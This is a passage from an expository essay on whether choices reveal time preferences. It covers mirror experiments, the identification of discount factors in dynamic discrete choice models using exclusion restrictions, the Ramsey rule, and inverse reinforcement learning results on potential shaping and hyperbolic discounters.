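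That remainder may not be a true preference, however. Gabaix and Laibson's agent has trouble imagining future rewards, but nothing in the model prevents her from multiplying by 0.96 correctly, so she would get every mirror right. The subtraction would then leave all of her apparent discounting classified as preference, even though she is perfectly patient. She would also be drawn to money today, because she sees immediate rewards without noise.

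The mirrors can therefore reveal trouble with combining amounts and delays, but not trouble with foreseeing what a reward will be like. Conversely, Enke and colleagues point out that a model based on the difficulty of foreseeing the future can't explain errors in a task that has no future, unless someone reinterprets the model. People may well have both problems. A woman deciding whether to start exercising mostly has to imagine how she will feel and has little arithmetic to do, so Gabaix and Laibson's explanation seems more relevant to her than the mirror results.

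### What a defender of time preference can reply

One objection is that two tasks may produce the same pattern for different reasons. Economists have debated this mostly for gambles, for which Oprea had built similar mirrors. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the gamble is a 10 percent chance of $25, and its mirror is 10 percent of $25 for certain. Oprea's subjects valued the gambles and the mirrors almost identically, which suggested that familiar attitudes to risk are really mistakes.

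Four critics attributed the pattern in the mirrors to a confusing experiment, as one of them reported in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025). Three-quarters of the subjects got at least one training question wrong, and when those subjects were excluded, the median subject no longer showed the pattern. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern was still present in the average.

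In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) then ran new experiments with more than 4,000 people. Some of their riskless problems offered a choice between a plain amount and an amount that subjects had to calculate. The plain amount was the better choice half the time, but subjects chose it 64 percent of the time, as though they were avoiding a risk. In a later experiment, subjects saw a reminder in a red box that there was no risk, and they chose the plain amount 56 percent of the time. In real gambles, subjects chose the safe amount about 76 percent of the time in both experiments. Much of the similarity between choices in the two tasks seems to have come from subjects mistaking the riskless problems for gambles.

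A similar confusion seems less likely in the time mirrors. Subjects would have to misread "shrunk 12 times" as "in 12 months", although the instructions repeatedly said the money would arrive immediately. Those who started with the mirrors also didn't know that questions about delay would follow.

Another of Bernheim and colleagues' explanations applies more easily here. People who dislike calculating may knowingly fall back on a habit from a more familiar task. A subject might use the same rule of thumb to value $50 shrunk 12 times as she uses to value $50 in a year. The rule gives the wrong answer in the mirror, but it may match her preferences when the delay is real. Her answers in the two tasks would then show the same pattern and be correlated, even if her delayed choices contained no error.

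Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, reply that their conclusion about delayed money has always rested on people's doubts, their inconsistent answers, and the effect of making the problems harder, as well as on the mirrors. This is a good answer to the rule-of-thumb story, which doesn't explain why writing a date as arithmetic should make someone's preferences more hyperbolic.

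The doubts are weaker evidence than the other two. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, people who were unsure about a gamble most often said it was because they couldn't know what they would get. Enke and Graeber repeated the survey and asked those people what they meant. About three-quarters said that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which option they preferred. Someone unsure about a payment next year may likewise have done the sums correctly but not know how much she will need the money.

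Enke and Graeber now think that "mistake" is sometimes the wrong word, and suggest "imperfect information" as a middle ground. A person who doesn't fully know her own preferences isn't choosing badly if she does her best with what she knows, but her choices don't reveal what she would want if she knew more. Similarly, the driver approaching the pothole was reasonable to stay on course given what she could see, but a passenger who saw the pothole should still have warned her.

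Some people seem to welcome advice to be more patient. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow such advice from experts. Even if nervous people defer to experts about everything, it would be odd for them to give up so easily on something they really valued.

### Other reasons to take the money now

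Even if the defender loses this argument, the mirrors explain only why impatience declines with delay, not why people discount so steeply, because Enke and colleagues chose the 4 percent shrinkage to match the monthly rate at which their subjects discounted real delays. Part of that steepness may be unrelated to low concern for the future or bad planning.

A delayed payment may never come. Suppose a subject thinks one in ten delayed payments will go missing, however short the delay. Her weights are then 1, 0.9, 0.9 and so on, the same as under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9 and δ = 1, although she is perfectly patient. Doubt about the payer can also make the weights decline gradually. If she thinks the payer is equally likely to be reliable or to have a 50 percent chance of defaulting at each step, her weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, which fall by a quarter, then a sixth,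 then a tenth. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes separating such uncertainty from temptation by asking whether people would rather commit themselves or stay flexible. Enke and colleagues told the subjects in their hypothetical problems to assume that every payment would arrive, which should remove this explanation if the subjects complied.

Most people also get less reward from each additional dollar, so a payment that is 21 percent larger is less than 21 percent more rewarding. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year. If reward is proportional to money, she discounts at 21 percent a year. If reward is proportional to the square root of money, she is comparing rewards of 10 and 11, so her discount rate is only 10 percent.

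Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, applied this correction to a sample of Danish adults. They used choices between gambles to measure how quickly the value of extra money declines, and choices about delay to measure discounting. The resulting discount rates were significantly lower than those in earlier studies. The method assumes that the same curve applies to choices about gambles and delays, which is open to question. A square-root curve also can't produce the hyperbolic pattern, because it makes an exponential discounter look more impatient by the same proportion at every delay.

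Finally, people's choices between money now and money later can reflect the interest rates they face rather than their patience. Someone with a credit card debt at 25 percent interest should take $100 today over $120 in a year, even if she is perfectly patient, because paying off $100 of the debt now saves her $125 in a year. Someone with plenty of savings at 3 percent should prefer $104 in a year to $100 today, however impatient she is, because she can spend $100 of her savings now and use the $104 to replace it and the lost interest. An observer who didn't know about the debt or the savings would think the first woman was the impatient one.

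## If the agent is assumed to plan well, do its choices reveal its discount function?

Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices usually assume that people plan well. Suppose an observer assumes this about the woman at the gym. That means she knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, foresees her own later choices, and always takes the best action, apart from some random noise. As before, the observer knows her full policy but not her rewards or her discount function.

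Assuming the agent plans well rules out the patient bad planner, the naive discounter and the absurd planners. But we still can't tell from behavior whether a woman is impatient and mildly dislikes exercise or is patient and hates it.

### One unknown too many

Suppose that going home has a reward of 0 and exercising has a reward of u today. Exercising also raises the value of everything that happens from tomorrow on by 10. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter multiplies tomorrow's value by βδ. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds that she exercises (the log-odds) equals the difference in value between the two actions:

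log-odds = u + βδ × 10.

If she exercises half the time, her log-odds of exercising are 0. Any value of βδ fits this as long as u = −10βδ. For example, βδ = 0.9 with u = −9 fits as well as βδ = 0.5 with u = −5.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for the general case. With S states and A actions, a policy contains S(A − 1) independent probabilities, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. An exponential discounter has one discount factor, S(A − 1) rewards (after the observer sets the reward of one action in each state to 0), and S²A numbers describing her beliefs about where each action leads. With ten states and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and only 10 probabilities.

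Assuming her beliefs are correct removes 200 of the unknowns, because the observer can see what each action leads to. This leaves 11 unknowns for 10 probabilities, so the observer is one equation short. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter has two discount factors, which leaves the observer two equations short.

### Why every pair of discount factors fits

John Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar developed the result in 2002. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extended it to sophisticated agents with present bias. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any choice probabilities and any β and δ, exactly one set of rewards with the reward of a reference action set to 0 would make an agent with those discount factors choose with those probabilities.

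The proof works backward from the last date. Suppose it is Monday and the gym will close for good after Wednesday. Exercising makes the woman fit the next day, and going home leaves her unfit. Nothing comes after Wednesday's choice, so discounting does not affect it, and her log-odds of exercising that day equal the reward of exercising. If the log-odds are −1 when she is unfit and 1 when she is fit, those are the rewards.

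The observer can now work out how much she gains by arriving on Wednesday fit. With softmax noise, a choice between rewards of 0 and u is worth ln(1 + e^u) on average, which is 1.313 if she is fit and 0.313 if she is unfit, so arriving fit is worth 1 more than arriving unfit. On Tuesday, her log-odds of exercising equal that day's reward for exercising plus βδ. If the log-odds are −1.5 when she is unfit, the reward must be −1.5 − βδ. The observer can therefore find a reward that matches these log-odds for any β and δ.

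Monday works the same way, with one complication. On Monday, she counts Wednesday's rewards δ times as much as Tuesday's, but on Tuesday she will count them only βδ times as much. A sophisticated woman foresees this, so the observer calculates the value of being fit on Tuesday from the choices she will actually make then. The table shows the rewards that would give two women log-odds of −1 when unfit on Monday and 0 when fit on Tuesday.

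| | Log-odds when unfit | Reward if β = 1, δ = 0.9 | Reward if β = 0.625, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1 | −1.44 | −1.29 |
| Tuesday | −1.5 | −2.40 | −2.00 |
| Wednesday | −1 | −1 | −1 |

One woman is a patient exponential discounter and the other has a strong present bias, yet they exercise equally often every day. The calculation always works because each day's reward can be set to whatever value balances the equation. Abbring and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for problems that never end.

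A good fit is therefore no evidence for a particular discount factor. Most studies fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026). If the rewards are unrestricted, a study that fixed it at 0.3 would fit the choices just as well. Studies that estimate it often find values below 0.9, so the usual choice may make people look more patient than they are.

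### A change that affects only the future

An observer can get another equation by finding something that changes the future benefit of an action without changing how the action feels today. Suppose the woman's doctor tells her that she has high blood pressure. Exercising now raises the value of her future by 14 instead of 10, but a workout is exactly as unpleasant as before. If her log-odds rise from 0 to 2, so that she exercises about 88 percent of the time, then

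u + βδ × 10 = 0 and u + βδ × 14 = 2.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 4βδ = 2, so βδ = 0.5 and u = −5. A woman with βδ = 0.9 would have responded more strongly to the news. Her log-odds would have risen to 3.6, and she would have exercised 97 percent of the time.

The assumption that u stays the same is an exclusion restriction. Many applied studies rely on one, and *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) collects several examples. In one, patients in the American Medicare program paid 25 percent of the cost of their drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same share of the next small prescription as a patient who has spent $600, but will soon face a much higher price. If patients cut back as they approach the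 threshold, they must be thinking ahead. In another example, drivers in a gasoline loyalty scheme bought more often as they got closer to a reward.

Exclusion restrictions are easier to defend than an arbitrary discount factor, but they can be wrong. A patient who has already spent $2,400 is probably sicker than one who has spent $600, so the next prescription may matter more to that patient today. In the gym example, high blood pressure might make a workout feel worse. If the condition lowers the reward from −9 to −10.6, a woman with βδ = 0.9 has log-odds of −10.6 + 12.6 = 2, the observed value. An observer who assumed that workouts felt the same with or without high blood pressure would conclude that βδ was 0.5.

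More data can sometimes reveal such a mistake. With βδ = 0.5 and u = −5, a future benefit of 20 should produce log-odds of 5. If it doesn't, at least one assumption is false, but the failed prediction doesn't show whether it is the exclusion restriction, the quasi-hyperbolic formula or the assumption that she plans well.

The calculation also depends on the softmax rule, which turns 88 percent into a difference in value of 2. If the noise sometimes produces much larger shocks than the softmax rule allows, a difference of 3.6 could lead her to exercise only 88 percent of the time, and βδ = 0.9 would fit after all. Abbring and Daljord cite Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, who showed that if the observer knows almost nothing about the shape of the noise, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is possible again.

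### How one restriction can leave two answers

Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction may not identify the discount factor, even for an exponential discounter, because the future benefit can depend on how she discounts. Many economists had believed that such a restriction would always identify the discount factor.

Suppose the doctor's news means that exercise will do the woman an additional 4 units of good tomorrow but 4 units of harm the day after, perhaps because it strains her knees. The log-odds then change by 4γ − 4γ². If they rise by 0.64, both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 fit. She may respond this weakly because she hardly cares about tomorrow (γ = 0.2), or because she cares a lot about tomorrow but also about the harm to her knees the day after (γ = 0.8).

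Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. The first gives next period's rewards about a third of the weight of current ones, and economists routinely assume the second. Abbring and Daljord also prove that an exclusion restriction normally leaves only a finite number of possible discount factors, as long as the observer rules out values extremely close to 1. This is a big improvement on the whole range from 0 to 1, but the remaining values can be far apart.

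Magnac and Thesmar had found a restriction that does give a single answer, 0.31 in the same example. But it requires two states to have the same "current value", which includes the consequences of taking one action now, the reference action next and the best actions after that. It is hard to think of a natural event that would leave this quantity unchanged while changing the rest of the future. Some applied papers wrongly cite the result as covering ordinary exclusion restrictions.

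A single answer is also guaranteed in some problems where an action makes the past irrelevant. For example, once a bus company has replaced an engine, it no longer matters how worn the old one was. Waiting one more month therefore has no effect after the next replacement, so the equation for γ has no squared term that could produce a second solution.

### Separating present bias from long-run discounting

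The doctor's news revealed only the product βδ. A weight of 0.5 on the next step fits both an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 and a quasi-hyperbolic one with β = 0.625 and δ = 0.8.

To separate β from δ, the observer needs a reward that arrives later, such as one two steps away, which has a weight of βδ². Suppose that on some days the only benefit of exercising is 12, received the day after tomorrow, and her log-odds of exercising are −0.2. Then −5 + 12βδ² = −0.2, so βδ² = 0.4. Dividing by βδ = 0.5 gives δ = 0.8, so β = 0.625. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 would have log-odds of −2 on those days and would exercise 12 percent of the time instead of 45 percent.

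Real problems are harder, because what happens the day after tomorrow usually depends on what she chooses tomorrow. Abbring and colleagues account for this in their equations for a sophisticated agent and show that two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite number of pairs (β, δ). In their simplest example, with three periods, only one pair is left.

This works much better with unlimited data than with a large sample. Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-period problem with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, and recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. They then drew 100 data sets of a million simulated people each. The estimates of βδ were fairly close to the true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread out along the curve βδ = 0.4. In the equations for this problem, β and δ mostly appear as βδ or its square, and only one term could distinguish them.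 That term tends to move with the others, so a small sampling error can make a present-biased population look exponential.

For this reason, Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for more direct signs of present bias, such as preference reversals and a willingness to pay for commitment.

### Mammograms and bed nets

The difficulty matters for health policy. A woman who doesn't go for a mammogram may dislike the procedure, care little about her future health, or expect to go next year and then put it off again. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) tried to separate these explanations using American data and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. This would suggest that some women skip mammograms against their own long-run preferences.

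Fang and Wang's model relaxes the assumption of good planning by letting a woman underestimate how present-biased she will be. This adds a third parameter to β and δ. They assumed that certain variables affect the future but not the present, and offered a proof that these exclusion restrictions make the model "generically" identified.

In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019), Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord call Fang and Wang's proof incorrect and incomplete, and they also object to what it set out to prove. Fang and Wang's definition of "generic" allows exceptions as long as they make up a negligible share of all imaginable data sets. But the data sets that a model can produce may also be a negligible share. A model could therefore count as generically identified even if it is not identified in any case that could arise, and the comment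 gives an example of such a model. Without exclusion restrictions, Abbring and Daljord count three more unknowns than equations, so a valid proof would have to close a large gap.

Fang and Wang's model may still be identified even though the proof failed. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that this is possible, and that the model in a similar study of welfare benefits is identified. But their simulations give another reason for caution about the mammography results, because even in an identified model they needed data on more than a million people to distinguish β from δ with any precision.

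Aprajit Mahajan and co-authors studied a similar decision, whether to get a bed net treated with insecticide. Getting a net takes money and effort now, and prevents malaria later. They proved that a particular set of exclusion restrictions identifies the preferences of partially naive people in a model with three periods. Their result is narrower than Fang and Wang's claim, which covered problems without an end date. Abbring and colleagues allow longer problems and more kinds of exclusion restriction, but must assume that people foresee their own choices perfectly.

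Daljord, Nekipelov and Park proved in 2019 that the whole discount function can be recovered, without assuming that it is quasi-hyperbolic, in problems where one of the available actions permanently ends the decision.

### Watching choices change as the end approaches

In the proof of Theorem 1, the reward for exercising could differ from day to day, which is why any discount factors would fit. If the observer instead assumes that this reward is the same every day, changes in behavior must come from changes in what lies ahead.

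*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) turns this into a simple calculation for an exponential discounter. In its example, a firm decides each period whether to repair a machine, which may be in good condition or worn. Repairs cost the same at every date, but the probability that the firm repairs a machine in good condition rises from 25 percent to 27 percent and then to 34 percent. The log-odds of repair rise by 0.106 between the first two dates and by 0.305 between the last two.

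The second rise shows how the value of a repair changes later. Liu and Lin use it and the rates at which machines wear out to calculate that a firm with γ = 1 would have raised its log-odds by 0.132 between the first two dates. The actual rise was only 0.106, 80 percent as much, so γ = 0.8. They don't need to know the machine's value after the last date. With only two dates, any γ would fit, because the observer could explain the first rise by assuming a larger or smaller change in later values.

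The method can require more dates when a problem has more states, and it fails if behavior doesn't change over time, because every discount factor then fits. It can also be very imprecise. In a simulation where choices contained little information about discounting, the typical 95 percent confidence set from 10,000 histories covered the whole range that Liu and Lin searched. With a million histories, it was still 0.74 wide.

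Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, had already used changes over time to identify β, δ and the rewards of a sophisticated agent. Liu and Lin compared an adapted version of this method with their own on simulated present-biased agents with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.8. Allowing for present bias made the estimates of δ less biased on average but more variable. Even with a million histories, their typical error was 0.109, compared with 0.083 for the methods that wrongly assumed exponential discounting. A researcher who cares only about δ may therefore get a more accurate estimate by assuming exponential discounting, even when the agent is known to be present-biased.

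Another approach is to observe several people who look different distances ahead. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Yao and co-authors (2024) that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and discount factors. The gym example shows why this could work. Suppose one person considers only today, a second considers today and tomorrow, and both have the same rewards and γ. The first person's log-odds equal u, say −5. If tomorrow's benefit is 10 and the second person's log-odds are 0, then −5 + 10γ = 0, so γ = 0.5.

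But this requires the observer to know how far ahead each of them looks. Someone with a short planning horizon whose log-odds of exercising are −5 exercises less than 1 percent of the time, as would someone who considers every future date but cares about none of them. The observer can't tell from behavior alone which of them has the short planning horizon.

Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, avoid assumptions about which rewards are equal by using changes in the options people have. For example, a gym might be more likely to turn a member away if she missed her last two bookings. Missing a booking can then lower her chance of getting in later, and the observer can see this effect in the gym's records. Schiraldi and Levy prove that such a rule can identify both an exponential discounter's γ and her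 rewards, without setting the reward of any action to 0 in every state. But the rule must depend on at least the last two periods, which excludes the many models in which only the last choice matters. Separating β from δ requires more, such as an option that lets people commit themselves after a delay.

### Assuming less about the rewards

An observer who doesn't believe two rewards are exactly equal may still be confident about which is larger. A workout is probably at least as unpleasant for the woman when she has high blood pressure. Under any assumed βδ, her reward is −10βδ without high blood pressure and 2 − 14βδ with it. The second is no higher than the first only if βδ is at least 0.5.

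Another comparison can give an upper limit on βδ. Suppose a workout is at least as pleasant as usual when the gym is quiet, and she also gets more done, so the future benefit is 15. If her log-odds on quiet days are 3, her reward is 3 − 15βδ. This must be at least her usual reward of −10βδ, so βδ can be at most 0.6. The observer has now narrowed βδ to between 0.5 and 0.6 without assuming that any two workouts feel the same.

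Hao and colleagues develop this idea for exponential discounters, using restrictions that economists often believe for other reasons. One such restriction is that a farmer's payoff rises with the profitability of the crop, and restrictions of this kind give a range for γ. Others, such as that doubling all prices doubles a firm's costs, can narrow γ to a few values.

Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. On some fields, farmers planted corn again after corn about 40 percent of the time. Assuming only that higher profitability means a higher payoff, the researchers found that the annual discount factor for these fields lies between 0.681 and 0.848. If payoffs are proportional to money, the farmers treat $100 now as equal to between $118 and $147 next year.

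That is surprisingly impatient for people running a business, and the whole range is below the values most studies assume. Some of the farmers may rent their fields and expect to lose them, which would make them look impatient even if they weren't. Others may give too little thought to how a second year of corn will affect later harvests. The range is a credible estimate of which discount factors fit, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

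### The same problem in public policy

Governments face a similar problem when they decide how much to spend on projects whose benefits come much later, such as reducing carbon emissions. Economists often start from the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, which describes how people who plan well would save:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which people discount future well-being just because it is in the future. The parameter η measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, so it takes a higher interest rate to persuade them to save.

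Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent and growth is 2 percent. These figures fit both ρ = 0 and η = 2, because 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, and ρ = 2 percent and η = 1, because 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. In the first case, people care as much about well-being in a hundred years as about well-being today, but think an additional dollar will do less good then because everyone will be richer. In the second case, well-being in a hundred years counts for only 14 percent as much as well-being today.

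As long as growth stays at 2 percent, the two accounts imply the same discount rate, and a benefit of $1 billion in a hundred years is worth about $20 million today under both. But if a government expects growth of only 1 percent over the next century, the first account implies a discount rate of 2 percent and the second a rate of 3 percent. The same benefit is then worth $138 million under the first and $52 million under the second.

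A period of slower growth could separate the two accounts, much as the doctor's news did for the woman at the gym. If the interest rate fell to 2 percent when growth fell to 1 percent, then η = 2 and ρ = 0. But this assumes that ρ and η stayed the same, that nothing else affected interest rates, and that households save as a perfect planner would. If people save too little because they plan badly, their mistakes will show up in the calculation as pure time preference, and a government that relies on it would give future generations less weight because of those mistakes.

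### What these methods take for granted

An observer can often narrow down the discount function a great deal if the agent plans well and has correct beliefs, and if there is a credible restriction on rewards. But these methods don't test whether the agent plans well. The observer at the gym concluded from the woman's response to the doctor's news that βδ = 0.5. A patient woman whose planner mistakenly halves tomorrow's value would respond the same way, and so would a patient one who plans perfectly but believes that exercise does half as much good as it does.

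Liu and Lin solve for the discount factor by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. An, Hu and Xiao had used the same two equations in 2021 to solve for people's beliefs, taking the discount factor as given. The same change in behavior can therefore measure either impatience or how badly people misjudge the future, depending on whether the observer fixes beliefs or the discount factor.

Abbring and colleagues describe a study in which Daljord, Dubé and Kong used margarine purchases to estimate how much shoppers discount the future. Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time, so a shopper who thinks ahead should be wary of getting used to an expensive one. The researchers assumed that the prices of other brands don't affect how much someone enjoys the brand they buy. They estimated an exponential discount factor of 0.41 per week, which gives a reward four weeks away less than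 3 percent of the weight of a reward today. Hardly anyone who cared so little about next month would pay into a pension or study for an exam. It seems much more likely that shoppers don't think about their future brand loyalty when they buy margarine. The estimate may still predict their purchases well, but it is poor evidence of how much they care about next month.

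## If the discount function is known, can we work out what a patient version of the agent would do?

It is hard to infer a discount function from choices, but suppose a helper knows exactly how the woman at the gym weights future rewards and whether she foresees her own changes of mind. The helper regards her impatience as a flaw and wants to know what she would do without it. The obvious plan is to use her discount function to infer her rewards from her behavior, and then find the best course of action for those rewards when all times count equally.

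In general this plan fails, because her behavior doesn't show how much of an action's value comes now and how much comes later.

### Two reward functions that fit equally well

Suppose an agent can choose between A, which gives a reward of 10 at the next step, and B, which gives a reward of 6 now. The agent weights rewards at the next step by 0.5, so A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. It prefers B, and under the softmax rule with σ = 1 it picks B 73 percent of the time.

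Suppose instead that A pays 5 now and nothing later. A is still worth 5 to the agent, so it chooses as before. But a patient agent, which gives the next step a weight of 1, would value A at 10 under the first reward function and choose it, and would value A at 5 under the second and choose B.

Many other reward functions fit too. If A brings a reward of L at the next step, it must pay 5 − 0.5L now to match the agent's behavior. Raising the weight on the next step from 0.5 to w then makes A worth

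5 + (w − 0.5)L.

The helper therefore needs to know L, though a rough idea may be enough for a small correction. If L is between 0 and 10, then A is worth at most 6 at w = 0.6, and B is still at least as good. But at w = 1, A could be worth anything from 5 to 10.

### Potential shaping works like a loan

The second reward function gives the agent 5 more than the first when it chooses A, and 10 less at the next step. An agent that gives the next step's reward a weight of 0.5 is indifferent to this change, because 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. A patient agent, which weights both steps equally, would lose 5.

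Potential shaping attaches such loans to states. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999, as a way to give a learning program extra rewards as hints without changing which policy is best. Choose any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and repays Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. Since it discounts the repayment by γ, the two cancel. All that remains is the repayment of Φ(s) for the state it is in now, which is the same for every action and so can't affect its choice. In the example, the state after A has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0.

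If the discount factor changes to γ′ while the added rewards stay the same, those rewards no longer cancel out. Entering s′ now brings a net gain of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), which depends on where the action leads, so the agent's choices can change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same explanation for why two reward functions can be equivalent at one discount rate but rank policies differently at another.

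For an exponential discounter who follows the softmax rule, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that whatever value the observer assigns to being in each state, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the agent's policy, so the observer is missing one number per state.

One way to fill in the missing numbers is to give every state a value of 0. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Since every future state is worth 0, a softmax agent with these rewards would behave the same way however much it discounted the future. So no behavior of a softmax agent can prove that more patience would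 change what it does.

This is also a practical problem. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume the agent is myopic, which amounts to giving every state the same value. A helper who took the rewards from such a method and made the agent patient would get the original behavior back.

### Discounters who change their minds

Skalse and Abate extend these results to agents that don't discount exponentially. They add softmax noise to the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents from the gym example, and call the noisy versions Boltzmann-naive, Boltzmann-sophisticated and Boltzmann-resolute.

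The sophisticated agent has to consider how it will break ties. Suppose tomorrow it will be indifferent between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 a day later. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is in days, these are worth 1/2 and 2/3 to it today, so it cares which one it will choose. Skalse and Abate assume it will choose at random between equally good actions, so it values the choice today at 7/12, the average of the two.

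Their Theorem 6 says that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-sophisticated policy if and only if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some potential Φ, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the sophisticated agent's values for each action under the two reward functions. Theorem 7 says the same about the naive agent and its values. Any potential is possible, so the observer is again missing one number per state. But there is no simple formula for the new rewards, as there is with exponential discounting. The observer has to work backward from the last step.

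In the gym example, suppose the later benefit of exercise is 0 instead of 30. At the gym, exercising must still be worth −1, so its reward is now −1 instead of −16. The reward for buying depends on whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. The naive agent valued buying at 1 because it expected to exercise. With the new rewards it expects to go home, so buying itself must have a reward of 1. The sophisticated agent already expected to go home, so its reward for buying is still −1.

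| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best course if all times count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Same behavior if naive | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |
| Same behavior if sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go straight home |

So even if the helper knows that the woman is a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, and knows the exact probability of each of her actions, the first two rows are both possible. If she is sophisticated, the first and third rows are possible. In each case, one row implies that she should exercise, and the other that she is already following the best course.

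Theorem 9 shows that this problem arises in any environment where some action affects the chance of reaching some state before the end. Suppose the helper wants to know the best policy for an exponential discounter with discount factor γ. If d(1)/d(0) ≠ γ for the observed agent, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different optimal policy at γ. The proof adds a loan to the rewards, so that the agent receives x on entering a state and repays x/d(1) on leaving it. The loan makes no difference to the observed agent, but if x is large enough (or negative enough), it changes which policy is best at γ. For the woman at the gym, d(1) = 0.5, so the theorem covers every γ except 0.5.

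Even γ = 0.5 can cause trouble, because it matches her weight for the next step but not for the one after (1/4 instead of 1/3). By Theorem 8, if two discount functions differ at any delay short enough to matter, the same ambiguity arises in some environment. For example, suppose an agent can stop now or carry on for two more steps. Adding 1 to the reward for stopping and 3 to the reward at the end of the longer route makes no difference to the hyperbolic discounter, since 3 × 1/3 = 1. For the exponential discounter, the 3 is worth only 0.75, so stopping becomes more attractive.

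### How much the theorems rule out

These results cover only episodic environments, which end within a fixed number of steps. In an environment that never ends, the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so even a tiny reward at every step would have infinite total value.

Skalse and Abate's Theorems 8 and 9 cover resolute agents, but nobody has worked out exactly which reward functions fit one. This is difficult because a resolute agent discounts everything from the start of the episode, so it may act differently in the same state at different times. If it must choose at the start between 2 now and 3 a step later, it takes the 2, because 2 is more than 3/2. If it reaches the same choice after two steps, it waits, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. Shaping might then require rewards that change over time, which the model doesn't allow.

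More importantly, Theorems 8 and 9 prove only that a misleading reward function exists, and it may be one that nobody would believe. In the second row of the table, exercise has no later benefit, which anyone who knows much about exercise will doubt. If the later benefit is L, her behavior implies that a patient version of her at the gym would value exercising at L/2 − 1, so she should exercise as long as L is above 2. A helper who is confident that L is above 2 doesn't need to know whether it is 10 or 30, but that confidence has to come from something other than her choices.

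### Watching the agent in a second environment

An observer can learn how much of an action's value comes from later rewards by watching how the agent's choices change when those rewards become less likely. Suppose the later reward from A starts arriving only half the time. If A pays 0 now and 10 later, its value falls from 5 to 2.5, and the agent picks it 3 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. If A pays 5 now and nothing later, the agent's behavior doesn't change. The log-odds of choosing A fall by 0.25L, where L is the later reward, so the observer can calculate L. This works only because the observer knows that the weight on later rewards is 0.5. The observer can infer only the product of the weight and L from the choices, so a mistake about one causes a mistake about the other.

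Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for exponential discounters. If an agent has the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, an observer who knows its policies in both can determine those rewards up to a constant added to all of them. As before, adding a constant doesn't change the agent's choices in an environment that never ends, so the helper can work out what a patient version of the agent would do.

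We can also get the necessary information by observing two people with the same rewards but different, known discount factors. Someone who gives the next step a weight of 0.9 would prefer A under the first reward function and B under the second. But a helper who has found a patient person with the same tastes as the impatient one could just watch the patient person.

Watching one person whose circumstances change is more realistic. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that its results cover this case, as long as the person adapts to the change and the rewards stay the same. It also proves that the rewards can't be fully identified when some variables, such as the weather, change regardless of what anyone does. Some of this ambiguity doesn't affect what a patient version of the person would do. If the woman can't affect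 the weather, her enjoyment of sunshine in itself doesn't influence her choices, and it wouldn't if she were patient.

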